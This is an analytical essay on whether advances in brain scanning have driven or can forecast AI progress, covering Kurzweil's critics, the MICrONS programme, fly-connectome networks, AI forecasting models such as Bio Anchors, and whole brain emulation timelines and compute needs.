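One answer to Allen and Greaves is that the genome is too small to specify every detail of the brain. The 2005 book puts the number of connections in the brain at 100 trillion. If the inherited design is 200 million bits long, that is one bit for every 500,000 connections, so evolution can't have specified each connection separately. This is a good answer if Allen and Greaves meant that every tiny structure has its own inherited design, but a much weaker one if they meant regions or types of neuron, since 200 million bits could describe thousands of those in considerable detail.

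Kurzweil also argued that systems often become simpler to describe at a higher level. The physics of a transistor is complicated, but a few formulas are enough to describe a circuit of hundreds of transistors that multiplies two numbers. He expected that a model of a brain region could likewise leave out most of the chemistry inside its neurons.

The chip in the microprocessor experiment has a simple high-level explanation, as Kurzweil would expect, and undergraduates learn it. But seven analyses of complete data didn't find it. A simple explanation can therefore exist without becoming easier to discover as measurements get more detailed. Some of the variation that Allen and Greaves point to may not matter, which makes their argument less decisive, but researchers still have to find out which details they can ignore.

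Novella described a similar problem a year earlier. The last tenth of the genome was about as hard to sequence as the first, so faster machines led directly to faster progress. In other fields, he suggested, each small improvement might be ten times as hard as the one before. If research tools double in power every year, they take log₂ 10, or 3.3, years to become ten times as powerful, so progress would continue at a steady pace of one step every 3.3 years even though the tools were improving exponentially. If the tools doubled only every seven years, like the number of neurons recorded with electrodes, each step would take 23 years.

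This would explain how Linden could be right that brain data grow exponentially while understanding grows linearly. But the factor of ten was only an illustration, and neither Novella nor Allen and Greaves measured how quickly the difficulty rises. Novella's example was speech recognition, whose accuracy seemed to be levelling off in 2010. Accuracy improved a great deal in the following decade, when engineers switched to deep neural networks. A new method can therefore get past a plateau, as Kurzweil's theory of S-shaped curves predicts, although this one didn't come from better brain scans.

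### Whether insight has kept pace with data

Myers complained that Kurzweil had never said how much researchers already know about the brain, how much they need to know, or how quickly they are learning. Without those numbers, he wrote, calling the growth exponential explains very little, since a penny in the bank doesn't become a million dollars in 20 years. Money at a normal interest rate does grow exponentially, but to reach a million dollars in that time the penny would have to double about 27 times, or once every nine months.

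Kurzweil's 2005 book says that more than 50,000 neuroscientists were writing for over 300 journals, and that databases about the brain were growing exponentially. These figures measure effort and data. His count of a couple of dozen modelled brain regions comes closer to measuring understanding, although a model can reproduce some of what a region does and still be wrong about how it works.

The history of neuroscience gives some reason to doubt that insight grows in proportion to data. Many of the principles in Kurzweil's short history of the field came from tiny datasets. In 1928, Edgar Adrian reported that stronger stimuli make nerve cells fire more often, based on recordings from a toad's optic nerve. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked out how a spike travels by experimenting on squid neurons, chosen because they were large and easy to reach. In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts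 published the simplified model of a neuron that inspired artificial neural networks, decades before anyone could record hundreds of cells at once.

This comparison is unfair to recent work in one respect, because scientists can take decades to recognise which findings are important. Some discoveries also require recordings of many neurons. The replay of earlier experiences in the hippocampus, for example, is visible only in the order in which a group of cells fires. Larger recordings have therefore allowed neuroscientists to see new things, but this doesn't establish that ten times as much data brings ten times, or even twice, as much understanding.

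Critics have used medical progress to judge how much researchers understand. Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*, an opinion piece by a writer who debated Kurzweil in 2008, pointed out that the Human Genome Project had produced few of the treatments people expected, and that attempts to treat Alzheimer's disease had mostly failed. This is a reasonable warning against equating data with results. But treatments are a poor measure of understanding, because a drug can fail if it is toxic or comes too late in the disease, even when researchers understand the biology well.

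Jonas and Kording suggest better tests of understanding. One is whether researchers can replace part of a system with an artificial component that does the same job, which some engineers are trying to do for parts of the brain involved in sensing and memory. Another is whether a new method of analysis works on a chip, where researchers can check the answer, before they use it on a brain. Progress on either test would be more informative for a forecast than the size of the latest recording.

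### What engineers would have to understand

Some of the dispute arises because people use "understanding" to mean several kinds of knowledge. Jonas and Kording use a distinction from the neuroscientists David Marr and Tomaso Poggio, who separated the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses and the physical parts that carry out the procedure.

Copying a brain mainly requires knowledge of the physical parts. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, answered Allen that scanning lets people simulate systems they don't understand. The simulated chip partly supports this, since it runs Donkey Kong without anyone specifying what each transistor contributes to the game. But the team that built the simulation knew exactly how a transistor responds to its inputs. The photographs had also missed a layer with another 1,018 transistors, which the team filled in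 using its knowledge of circuit design.

Brain maps have bigger gaps, including the strengths of synapses and the rules by which those strengths change, and neuroscientists don't have a designer's knowledge to fill them in. According to Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, Allen and Greaves made the related point that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy isn't enough to simulate how it flies. So even copying a brain requires a good understanding of neurons and synapses.

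To reverse engineer a brain, engineers would need to know its procedure, meaning how it learns and what structure it starts with, but not what each neuron in an adult has come to represent. That is less than Myers implied when he wrote that researchers would need to know precisely how every protein works. But the analyses of the chip failed to recover its procedure, so reverse engineering is the plan for which better scanning is least likely to be enough.

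Engineers can train AI without either kind of knowledge about the brain. They have to choose a problem, a way of scoring the answers and a learning algorithm that works, whether or not the brain uses anything like it. They don't have to understand the finished program either. Jonas and Kording noted in 2017 that complex artificial neural networks were still "completely opaque", although researchers could inspect every number inside them. As with the chip, complete data had not produced a satisfying explanation.

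## What AI has taken from brain research

AI researchers have borrowed ideas from brain research since the 1940s, even though they can train a network without understanding a brain. But Kurzweil's argument depends on better scanning leading to better AI, so it matters which findings they borrowed and what instruments brain researchers needed to make them.

### The early borrowings

McCulloch and Pitts's 1943 model treated the nervous system as a net of simple units. According to *Understanding Information Processing in Human Brain by Interpreting Machine Learning Models* (2020), this work led to Rosenblatt's Perceptron of 1958, which learned from examples by adjusting the strengths of its connections. In 1949, the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that connections strengthen between cells that fire together, though he had no recordings of synapses changing. *Bridging Brains and Machines*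 (2025) traces Hopfield networks, which can recall a whole memory from part of it, to Hebb's idea.

The other well-known borrowings also came from simple tools:

| Idea in AI | Finding | Date of finding | Tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial neurons | Nerve cells are separate and send all-or-nothing spikes | 1880s to 1920s | Light microscopes and electrodes on nerves |
| Reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) | Animals repeat actions that bring rewards | 1898 | Timing cats as they escaped from boxes |
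| Attention (giving some inputs more weight) | People can follow one voice and ignore another | 1953 | Headphones |
| Convolutional networks | Cells in the visual cortex respond to edges at particular angles | 1959 and 1962 | Electrodes recording single cells |
| Experience replay (training again on stored experiences) | Cells in the hippocampus repeat earlier patterns of firing | 1994 | Electrodes recording dozens of cells at once |

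Of the ideas AI is said to have taken from brain research, only replay required recordings of many neurons, and AI may not have borrowed it at all. In 1992, the computer scientist Long-Ji Lin published a method for training a program on its stored experiences. Two years later, Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported that cells in a rat's hippocampus repeat their waking activity during sleep. In 2013, the company DeepMind presented a program that learned to play Atari games partly by using Lin's method. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, Marblestone describes the program as partly "a digital echo of hippocampal replay".

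The history of reward learning is similar. "Reinforcement learning" was a psychology term long before AI researchers adopted it, as a comment under *We need a field of Reward Function Design* points out. However, the computer scientist Richard Sutton developed one of its main algorithms, temporal-difference learning, without copying it from recordings of neurons. The algorithm predicts future reward and corrects its prediction using the error

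δ = *r* + γ*V*(next) − *V*(now)

where *r* is the reward just received, *V* is the predicted future reward in each situation, and γ makes later rewards count for less. In the 1990s, neuroscientists found that some dopamine neurons fire in a way that closely matches δ. In this case, AI gave neuroscience a theory that explained its data.

In *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, an interview from December 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggests that since the artificial neuron, AI researchers have usually found a method that works before someone noticed that the brain does something similar. Marblestone largely agrees that the best theories in computational neuroscience came from AI, though he takes the resemblance as a sign that both fields are on the right track.

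Even researchers who want closer ties between neuroscience and AI describe neuroscience's influence on AI as old or general. *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argues that neuroscience will drive the next revolution in AI, but acknowledges that it often guides AI through findings that are "decades old" and that exchanges between the fields have become much rarer. *The hardware is the software* (2023) adds that AI researchers may have reinvented some of these ideas independently.

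None of the borrowed ideas in the table required fMRI, a connectome or recordings of thousands of neurons. AI researchers would still have had all of these ideas if brain scanning had stopped improving in 1994.

### A model of hearing in a mobile phone

Kurzweil's favourite example, Lloyd Watts's model of hearing, copied the brain in much more detail. Watts built working models of parts of the auditory system between 1998 and 2002 and checked them with the neuroscientists who had done the original research. His company, Audience, then used them to remove background noise from phone calls. Watts (2007), in *Commercializing Auditory Neuroscience*, describes how the system works:

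1. It splits the sound into frequencies, as the inner ear does, and updates the result with every audio sample. Ordinary software often updates only every 10 milliseconds.
2. It measures cues that people use to tell sounds apart, such as pitch, direction and the moment a sound begins.
3. It groups pieces of sound with similar cues, on the assumption that they come from the same source.
4. It selects the speaker's voice and turns it back into audio.

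Unlike the brain, Audience's product turned sounds back into audio and used ordinary digital numbers instead of spikes. Watts accepted these differences because the product had to be commercially viable.

Audience released its first chip in 2008, after raising $45 million, according to MIT Technology Review's *Clear Calls* (2008). The technology eventually reached about 50 phone models (Scientific American's *Mimicking Ear Makes Mobile Calls Clear*). Watts had shown that engineers can turn knowledge of a brain system into a useful product, as Kurzweil expected. The early models took four years to build and the chip took ten to bring out, even though neuroscientists already understood the system well.

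But the example supports Kurzweil's computing curve more than his scanning curve. Watts based the early demonstrations on well-established findings, and he wrote that they became possible when personal computers reached 1 gigahertz. Newer scans helped him later. Watts (2012), in *Reverse-Engineering the Human Auditory Pathway*, credits fMRI and multi-electrode recordings with identifying the cortical regions responsible for separating sounds and understanding speech. The noise-cancelling chip was already on the market by then.

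The project also stayed narrow. Audience spent two years on speech recognition before deciding that clearer phone calls had more commercial value. In 2007, Watts thought a realistic model of the whole human auditory pathway might be ready between 2015 and 2020. Removing noise from a call requires modeling only a small part of that pathway and doesn't require understanding the speech.

### The MICrONS programme

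The most direct test of Kurzweil's route is Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS), a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Nextgov's *How Reverse-Engineering the Brain Could Help Machines Learn* (2015) reported that IARPA announced the programme in January 2015, hoping for "a quantum leap in machine learning". IARPA wanted algorithms that could learn a new category from one example, group objects without labels and identify the parts of a scene. The programme's head, Jacob Vogelstein, told Quanta Magazine (2016) that the plan was to reverse engineer the brain's algorithms and computations.

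The New York Times put the project's cost at $100 million. Its main scientific result, a map of part of the mouse visual cortex, came out in April 2025. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) gives the dimensions as 1.3 by 0.87 by 0.82 millimetres, or 0.93 cubic millimetres. The team filmed about 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos, then cut the tissue into 27,972 slices. The cutting took 12 days under constant human supervision, and imaging the slices with five electron microscopes took six months. The reconstruction contains more than 200,000 cells and about 500 million synapses, though the team has proofread only some of the neurons.

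This was a major achievement for neuroscience. In 1979, Francis Crick, who helped discover the structure of DNA, had given this kind of dataset as an example of the impossible. The team found, for example, that neurons with similar responses tend to connect to each other, both within and between visual areas.

It's much harder to find a contribution to AI. IARPA's summary of the programme, *MICrONS*, reports that in mid-2019 an algorithm informed by the brain outperformed the state of the art for the first time. It also reports that the teams ultimately delivered image-recognition algorithms that handled noise better. It doesn't identify the algorithm that outperformed the state of the art or the test used.

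A published experiment with MICrONS funding fits the description of better noise resistance. Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, showed mice 5,100 greyscale photographs and recorded about 8,000 neurons at a time. They used a predictive model to remove noise from the recordings, and then calculated how similarly the neurons responded to each pair of photographs. Finally, they trained an image-recognition network to minimise

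*L* = *L*(task) + α*L*(similarity)

The first term penalises wrong answers. The second penalises the network when its responses to two photographs are more or less alike than those of the mouse's neurons, and α sets the weight of this penalty.

The network had to sort small pictures into ten categories. With the heaviest noise added, it got about 50% right, compared with about 20% for an ordinary network. Networks trained on shuffled similarities improved less, so the mouse data seemed to contain something useful. But the network was still easy to fool deliberately. The median pixel change needed to cause a wrong answer was 0.0034, compared with 0.0025 for the ordinary network and 0.029 for the best existing defence. IARPA's claim to have beaten the state of the art must therefore refer to a different test or algorithm.

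Five years later, a Harvard team trained a network without mouse data that resisted noise about as well as the one trained with it. In *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024) noticed that the similarities Li and colleagues had used closely matched a direct comparison of the photographs' pixels, with a correlation of 0.83. They replaced the brain data with a simple rule that the network should treat two photographs as alike if their pixels are very similar, as opposites if their pixels are nearly opposite, and as unrelated otherwise.

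In one sense this is reverse engineering as Kurzweil imagined it. Researchers started with brain recordings and, as Li and colleagues had hoped, ended with a principle that could be used without them. But the principle is modest, and someone could have found it by experimenting with pixels.

Li and colleagues also used only recordings of activity. The wiring map has had less time to influence AI, and the early evidence is weak. *BioNIC* (Prasanth and Tivnan, 2026) used the connections in one column of the MICrONS tissue to decide which units in a small network could connect. The network identified the emotion in photographs of faces with 59.8% accuracy, compared with 71.2% for the winner of a 2013 contest on the same dataset. It also relied on standard convolutional layers that didn't come from the map.

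So far, AI has helped MICrONS more than the reverse. Neural networks traced the cells in the images. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* describes how a version of the mouse digital twin, trained on the recordings, helps researchers relate neurons' function to their anatomy.

Meanwhile, AI researchers made progress on the programme's original goals by other means. In 2018, MICrONS's manager, David Markowitz, gave the example that a person who has seen one Segway can recognise the next, and BrainFacts' *Teasing Out the Mysteries of the Brain to Enhance Artificial Intelligence* said that AI couldn't do this. Two years later, OpenAI's language model GPT-3 could often pick up a new text task from one example in its instructions. OpenAI achieved this by training a larger network on more text.

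### Fly brains as network designs

Several teams have tested whether the fruit fly's wiring makes a good design for an artificial network. They allow connections only between neurons that are connected in the fly, then usually set the strength of each connection through training. If the fly's particular wiring is useful, the network should outperform one with the same number of connections in different places.

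*Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) compared networks trained to move a simulated fly's body. The network with a real fly's wiring learned faster and steered more accurately than both a random network and one in which each neuron kept its number of connections but got different partners. *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) also found that the fly's wiring did better on visual tasks than randomised versions.

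*Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026) gives a reason for caution about the apparent advantage of fly wiring. In a motion-detection task, that advantage changed substantially when the comparison removed differences in the networks' starting values and used a stricter randomised network. *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026), which describes a network trained with the male fly's wiring, calls the overall evidence mixed and cites an earlier comparison in which random structures did about as well as biological ones.

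The positive results are plausible, especially for movement, since evolution shaped the fly's wiring to control a fly's body. But they give little reason to expect the same wiring to improve a language model, and none of these experiments compared a fly network with a leading AI system.

### What AI can do in late 2026

The strongest AI systems now outperform experts at some difficult intellectual work:

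- **Mathematics:** On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem from 1859 about prime numbers, found with the company's AI, Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities (November 2026), in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, certified the computer-checked proof as correct.
- **Medicine:** Microsoft AI (October 2026), in *Building Medical Superintelligence*, reported that its system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard simulated cases, compared with 36% for physicians who had reference materials.
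- **Forecasting:** In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026).
- **AI research:** Jaffe and Sherburn (October 2026), in *TasteVal*, gave eight research tasks to Claude Opus 5.5 and 24 human experts. Claude used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task.

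AI companies first train large language models to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text. They then use reinforcement learning to reward the models for good answers, such as a proof that passes a computer check or a program that runs correctly. Neither stage uses brain scans. Most of these models are based on the transformer, a 2017 design that Marblestone says "owes little to the brain", although it uses a form of attention.

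Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 looks much more plausible now than it did to most experts in 2005. It is still uncertain, because his idea of human-level intelligence also included moving through the physical world and responding properly to emotion. But AI can already do intellectual work that he expected to require principles from the human brain, and it could do so before researchers had mapped the wiring of even a mouse brain.

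If a machine meets his standard by 2029, that will support his forecasts of computing but not his use of the scanning curve to predict the date.

### The case for learning more from the brain

Marblestone thinks AI researchers have largely mastered network architectures and learning rules but neglected the brain's learning goals. They give their networks simple goals, such as predicting the next word, whereas evolution may have given the brain a large set of specialised goals that switch on at different ages and teach an animal what it needs to know.

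His argument draws on a theory by Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher. Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, and a steering subsystem, which is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The steering subsystem contains inborn reactions and produces the rewards that train the learning subsystem.

Inborn circuits have no information about what a person will later learn. When something small and dark skitters towards you and you flinch, the steering subsystem can detect the movement but can't identify a spider. Byrnes proposes that other circuits, which he calls Thought Assessors, learn to predict the flinch from activity in the cortex. Neurons that represent spiders help with the prediction, so their connections to the Thought Assessor get stronger. Later, hearing that there is a spider on your back is enough to set off the reaction.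 Byrnes thinks the same process could connect inborn social instincts to learned ideas such as friendship and status.

Some of the supporting evidence did require modern tools. Marblestone cites a 2023 mouse brain study that found a disproportionate number of cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as you would expect if most of the brain's detailed innate instructions are there and the cortex is left to learn. In fruit flies, about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron send signals to different parts of a learning centre, which suggests that even a small brain uses many separate teaching signals. These findings fit the theory, but they don't show that Thought Assessors exist, and Marblestone describes the theory as "far from validated in its details".

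Marblestone wants to identify the brain's architecture, learning rule and rewards. A wiring map could narrow down the possibilities by showing, for instance, how many kinds of reward signal there are and whether different areas of cortex have the same wiring. He doesn't expect a map to explain every circuit in an adult brain, and researchers would still need good theories to test against it.

Brain recordings could also help to train AI directly, as in Li and colleagues' experiment. *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex* (2021) found that training a network to predict monkey brain activity also made it more robust. Marblestone suggests that such training might help a network organise its knowledge more as people do. He thinks it hasn't caught on because recordings are scarce, and that if every iPhone were also a brain scanner, "we would be training AI with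 the brain signals". Given the Harvard result, though, there may be easier ways to get some of these benefits.

The strongest reason to think AI researchers can still learn from the brain is that people learn from far less data than language models do. People also keep learning throughout their lives, which Marblestone notes no current AI can fully do. Byrnes expects language models to fall short of true general intelligence for reasons like these, and thinks researchers will eventually develop a more brain-like design.

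The AI results of 2026 make this harder to believe, since they came from systems that lack most of the brain's specialised rewards. They don't refute it, because a system can prove a theorem and still learn inefficiently. Marblestone doesn't strongly claim that language models can't reach general intelligence. He says that they have learned language without human social drives, and that a capable AI might need only a few drives, such as curiosity. He thinks the details of the steering subsystem matter more for making AI safe than for making it capable, because they might explain why people care about each other.

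Marblestone has a professional interest in brain mapping because he runs Convergent Research, the organisation behind E11 Bio, but he acknowledges that mapping brains may come too late to improve AI. Comparing the reward systems of several mammals would cost hundreds of millions to a few billion dollars. He thinks this could help if transformative AI arrives around 2035, about ten years after the interview, but would make little difference if AI transforms the world within a few years of it. His case therefore depends on transformative AI arriving well after 2029.

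## How scanning progress enters a forecast

A forecaster can use the trend in brain scanning to predict when researchers will have a certain amount of brain data. To predict when machine intelligence will arrive, the forecaster also has to work out what else is needed to build it from that data and whether another approach will succeed sooner.

### Routes and requirements

Building machine intelligence from a brain takes scans, a way to turn them into a working model, and computers fast enough to run the model. The route is complete only when the last of these is ready. If they are ready in years *S*, *M* and *C*, the brain route finishes in

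*T*(brain) = max(*S*, *M*, *C*)

Machine intelligence arrives by whichever route finishes first. If training a program would succeed in year *T*(training), the arrival date is

*T* = min(*T*(brain), *T*(training))

The dates in this table are invented to show how the formulas work:

| Case | Scans | Model | Computers | Brain route finishes | Training succeeds | Machine intelligence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
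| Training is easy, slow scanning | 2060 | 2045 | 2030 | 2060 | 2035 | 2035 |
| Training is easy, fast scanning | 2040 | 2045 | 2030 | 2045 | 2035 | 2035 |
| Training is hard, slow scanning | 2060 | 2045 | 2030 | 2060 | 2070 | 2060 |
| Training is hard, fast scanning | 2040 | 2045 | 2030 | 2045 | 2070 | 2045 |

Getting the scans 20 years sooner makes no difference to when machine intelligence arrives if training succeeds in 2035, but brings it forward by 15 years if training takes until 2070. The gain is 15 years rather than 20 because the model would not be ready until five years after the scans.

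The table assumes that researchers can work on the model before the scans are finished. If they can't, the brain route finishes in max(*S* + *d*, *C*), where *d* is the delay between having the data and having the model. Each year saved on scanning then brings the finish a year closer, until computers become the obstacle. Kurzweil assumed that *d* is short. The delay was short for feeding and grooming in the fruit fly, but it has already lasted about four decades for the worm.

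Nobody knows these dates, so a forecaster must use probabilities. The expected gain from a small speed-up in scanning is the speed-up multiplied by the probability that scans are the last thing needed by the route that finishes first. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a brain route finishes first and, if it does, a 50% chance that scans are the last thing it needs. Getting scans a year sooner would then bring machine intelligence forward by an average of 0.025 years, or about nine days. These percentages are invented too, but anyone who uses a scanning curve to predict AI implicitly assumes that the real ones are high.

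Scans can also help indirectly by giving AI researchers ideas that make training succeed sooner. This doesn't require a complete scan or a working model, so it could matter even if researchers never complete the brain route. But an idea only helps if it arrives before training would have succeeded without it. For example, a discovery from a 2040 brain map would be too late if training would succeed in 2035 anyway.

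### Forecasts that use the brain to estimate computing needs

Some well-known forecasts use the brain only to estimate *C* or the computation needed for training, and these estimates require very little scanning. Moravec based his estimate of 10¹⁴ operations per second on the retina, and supercomputers passed that speed by 2005 without producing human-level AI. *Bio Anchors*, a wiki page about this kind of forecast, reports AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's explanation that Moravec ignored the training phase. A computer as fast as the brain may still be far too slow to train the software.

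Carlsmith didn't derive a date from his estimate of 10¹⁵ operations per second. Today's AI is at least compatible with this number. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo, one copy of a leading model runs on 8 to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak on the arithmetic that AI uses, so one copy has roughly ten times Carlsmith's figure available. This comparison doesn't really test his estimate, because chips rarely run at their peak and one copy can serve many people at once.

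Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors* report (2020) included training. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes how it worked:

1. Cotra made several estimates of how much computation it would take to train a human-level AI. Some started from the brain's computing power and varied the length of the tasks the AI had to learn. Another used the computation performed by every animal brain in evolutionary history, about 10⁴⁵ operations.
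2. She combined these into a weighted average.
3. She projected how quickly "effective" computation would grow, by multiplying growth in spending, in computation per dollar and in the efficiency of algorithms.
4. The forecast date was when the computation available would reach the computation required.

Her median was in the early 2050s. In 2023, Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which moved the median to 2043. Both expected effective computation to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but from 2020 to 2025 it grew about 10.7-fold a year. Most of the error came from algorithmic efficiency, which tripled each year instead of rising by the expected 30%. When John Crox put the newer growth rates into Davidson's model, the model gave 2030.

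A rough calculation shows why the growth rate mattered so much. Alexander puts the gap to be closed at about 12 orders of magnitude. Closing it takes 12/log₁₀ 3.6, or about 22 years, at 3.6-fold growth a year, and about 12 years at 10.7-fold. Counting from 2020 gives 2042 and 2032, close to the results of the full models. A thousandfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power would move the date by only about three years at the faster rate and five at the slower one. Even scans that settled how much computation a brain performs would therefore have improved Cotra's forecast less than a better measurement of algorithmic progress.

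Cotra relied mainly on a study of image-recognition programs, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months. She assumed that progress towards human-level AI would be slower, but later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks, where more improvements remain.

Alexander considers most of Cotra's method a success. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* disagrees, arguing that averaging several estimates helps only if the process that produced them is sound. The estimate from evolution consists almost entirely of computation by nematode worms, which has no obvious bearing on how hard it is to train an AI. Alexander had already answered that using only the most plausible estimate, which is based on the human brain, barely changes the result. The forecast therefore barely depends on the evolution estimate, but this doesn't show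 that the brain is a good guide to how much computation training requires. The critic also points out that recent AI gained a lot from using more computation for each answer, which Cotra's model left out. A commenter replied that this gain was small compared with the many powers of ten gained through training.

Some newer forecasts don't use the brain at all. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. One method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses "uplift", which is how many times faster AI makes those engineers. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is now 2, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that the milestone requires an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. That is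 about 21 months, which puts the milestone in spring 2028, counting from mid-2026.

This milestone is narrower than human-level intelligence, and the inputs are partly guesses. In the AI Futures Project's previous update, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. But all of the inputs concern AI itself, so the forecast doesn't change if brain scanning speeds up or stalls.

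### Forecasts of emulation

Scanning matters directly in forecasts of whole brain emulation. In their 2008 roadmap, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom expected human emulation to be possible before mid-century if modelling neurons' electrical behaviour is enough. If an emulation must also include the chemistry inside each cell, it would need far more data and computing power. *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* reports a later median estimate from Sandberg, 2064, and adds that researchers tend to expect another kind of human-level AI first.

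Schons gives an "optimistic" timeline in which a convincing mouse emulation arrives in the 2030s and a human one by the late 2040s. It has several conditions:

- Researchers must first succeed with an animal that has fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly or larval zebrafish.
- Funders must provide about $1 billion for the mouse and tens of billions for the human.
- The result would be a generic human brain built from many people's data, without any one person's memories or personality.

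Schons adds that the mouse brain could take ten years longer and the human brain 20 to 50 years longer, which could push the human date to nearly 2100. His budget assumes that equipment gets cheaper. At current prices, he estimates that the first human wiring map alone would cost about $100 billion.

Emulation forecasts therefore span half a century, while Alexander reports that most current forecasts of human-level AI fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s. The latest of these AI forecasts and the earliest emulation forecasts both fall in the 2040s, so the memo on emulation and the AI transition goes slightly too far in describing the two sets as having "essentially no overlap". Still, emulation would come first only if AI arrived near the end of its forecast range and emulation near the start of its own.

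### Why the 2026 memo expects AI first

The memo predicts human-level AI within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10. It argues that brain emulation can't be ready by then because scanning and modelling are both far behind. Nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain or tested an emulation of one.

He thinks the hardest problem is that the rules for how synapses change are missing. Imaging a synapse in enough detail destroys the tissue, so researchers can't watch the same synapse change over days. He suggests growing neurons in dishes, stimulating them and measuring the results. A million such measurements would cost about $100 million, and 100 million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. He doesn't know how many measurements would be enough.

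Lack of funding is another obstacle. Fewer than 500 people work specifically on emulation, and he puts their annual funding in the low tens of millions of dollars, while AI receives hundreds of billions. He accepts that comparable spending on emulation could change the timetable, but doesn't expect that level of spending before human-level AI arrives.

He also estimates how long emulation would take if human-level AI arrived tomorrow and helped with the work:

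| Step | Time |
| --- | --- |
| Work out how neurons compute and change | 3 to 12 months |
| Scan and test at least one mouse brain | 2 to 4 months |
| Scan a human brain | 2 to 4 months |
| Total, one after another | 7 to 20 months |

His own estimate is about six months if nearly everything goes right, and more realistically over a year. New neurons take one to three months to mature in a dish, and greater intelligence can't remove that wait unless simulations can replace most of the experiments.

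The memo's arguments agree with Schons's forecast partly because they draw on it, as well as on the work of Zanichelli and colleagues. The memo usefully explains why emulation would take so long, but it isn't an independent estimate of the date.

### The computers for an emulation

The memo estimates that one human emulation would require 10,000 to 40,000 H100 chips or their equivalent. The calculation starts with a fairly detailed model, in which each neuron has five compartments and every synapse updates 10,000 times a second. This model takes 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, 98% of them for synapses. An H100 performs 6.7 × 10¹³ operations per second on this kind of work, which can't use the chip's circuits for speeding up AI. The model would therefore need 209,000 chips, and moving data in and out of memory would raise the number to between 400,000 and a million.

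However, neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second, so almost all of those updates change nothing. If the program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, and stores numbers less precisely, it does far less calculation. Memory then becomes the limit. The synapses' strengths, connections and learning state fill about 3.5 million gigabytes, and each chip holds 80, so an emulation needs about 44,000 chips, which the memo rounds to 40,000. The memo's lower figure of 10,000 to 20,000 chips depends on deleting the weakest synapses, which nobody has shown to be safe in a detailed brain simulation.

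The estimate also assumes that tens of thousands of chips can exchange spikes quickly enough, and no published test covers a network that large. The Digital Twin Brain used 14,000 chips and ran at 1/120 of real speed, even with simplified neurons. But the conclusion probably holds even if the memo's estimate is too low by a factor of ten. The memo puts the world's stock at the equivalent of 40 million H100s by the end of 2026, so 40,000 would be 0.1% of the total and 400,000 would be 1%. In the formula for the brain route, *C* has probably already passed, so the remaining obstacles are scans and models.

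### Whether emulation research would speed up AI

The memo's author also considers the indirect effect, and estimates that spending $100 million on emulation research would bring human-level AI forward by about a day. The formula is

time saved = *F*₁ × *F*₂ × 1 year

where *F*₁ is the share of AI progress that comes from neuroscience and *F*₂ is the $100 million divided by a year's spending on neuroscience relevant to computation. The central values are 3% and 7%, which give 0.21% of a year, or 0.8 days. The low and high cases give 0.2 and 4 days. This is a rough calculation from an appendix written with the help of the AI model Claude, and several of its assumptions are open to question.

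The value of *F*₁ comes partly from a list of 20 important ideas in AI. Neuroscience strongly influenced only two of them, neural networks and, in 1989, convolutional networks. Counting the ideas equally understates neuroscience's past influence, since most of the others are improvements to neural networks. But the forecast depends on its future influence, and the long gap since 1989 is a reason to expect little. The author considers zero the single most likely value for *F*₁.

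The average could still be higher if neuroscience occasionally produces a breakthrough. The memo considers a 20% chance per decade of a discovery that saves five years. That averages one year saved per decade, so *F*₁ would be 10% and the average time saved would be 2.6 days, although such a small average can include a small chance of a very large effect.

The spending figures are inconsistent. The memo's main text puts basic neuroscience at $0.5 billion a year, a footnote suggests $2 billion to $4 billion, and the calculation uses $1 billion to $2 billion. With the lowest figure, *F*₂ is 20% and the central estimate becomes 2.2 days. With the highest, the estimate falls to about a quarter of a day. The results table also labels the gain "per year of AI timeline", which would mean eight days over a ten-year timeline, but according to the memo's explanation, the length of the timeline cancels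 out.

A more serious problem is the assumption that a dollar of emulation research helps AI as much as an average dollar of relevant neuroscience. It could easily help ten times as much, or hardly at all. Still, the $100 million would have to be almost 500 times as useful as average neuroscience spending to bring AI forward by a year.

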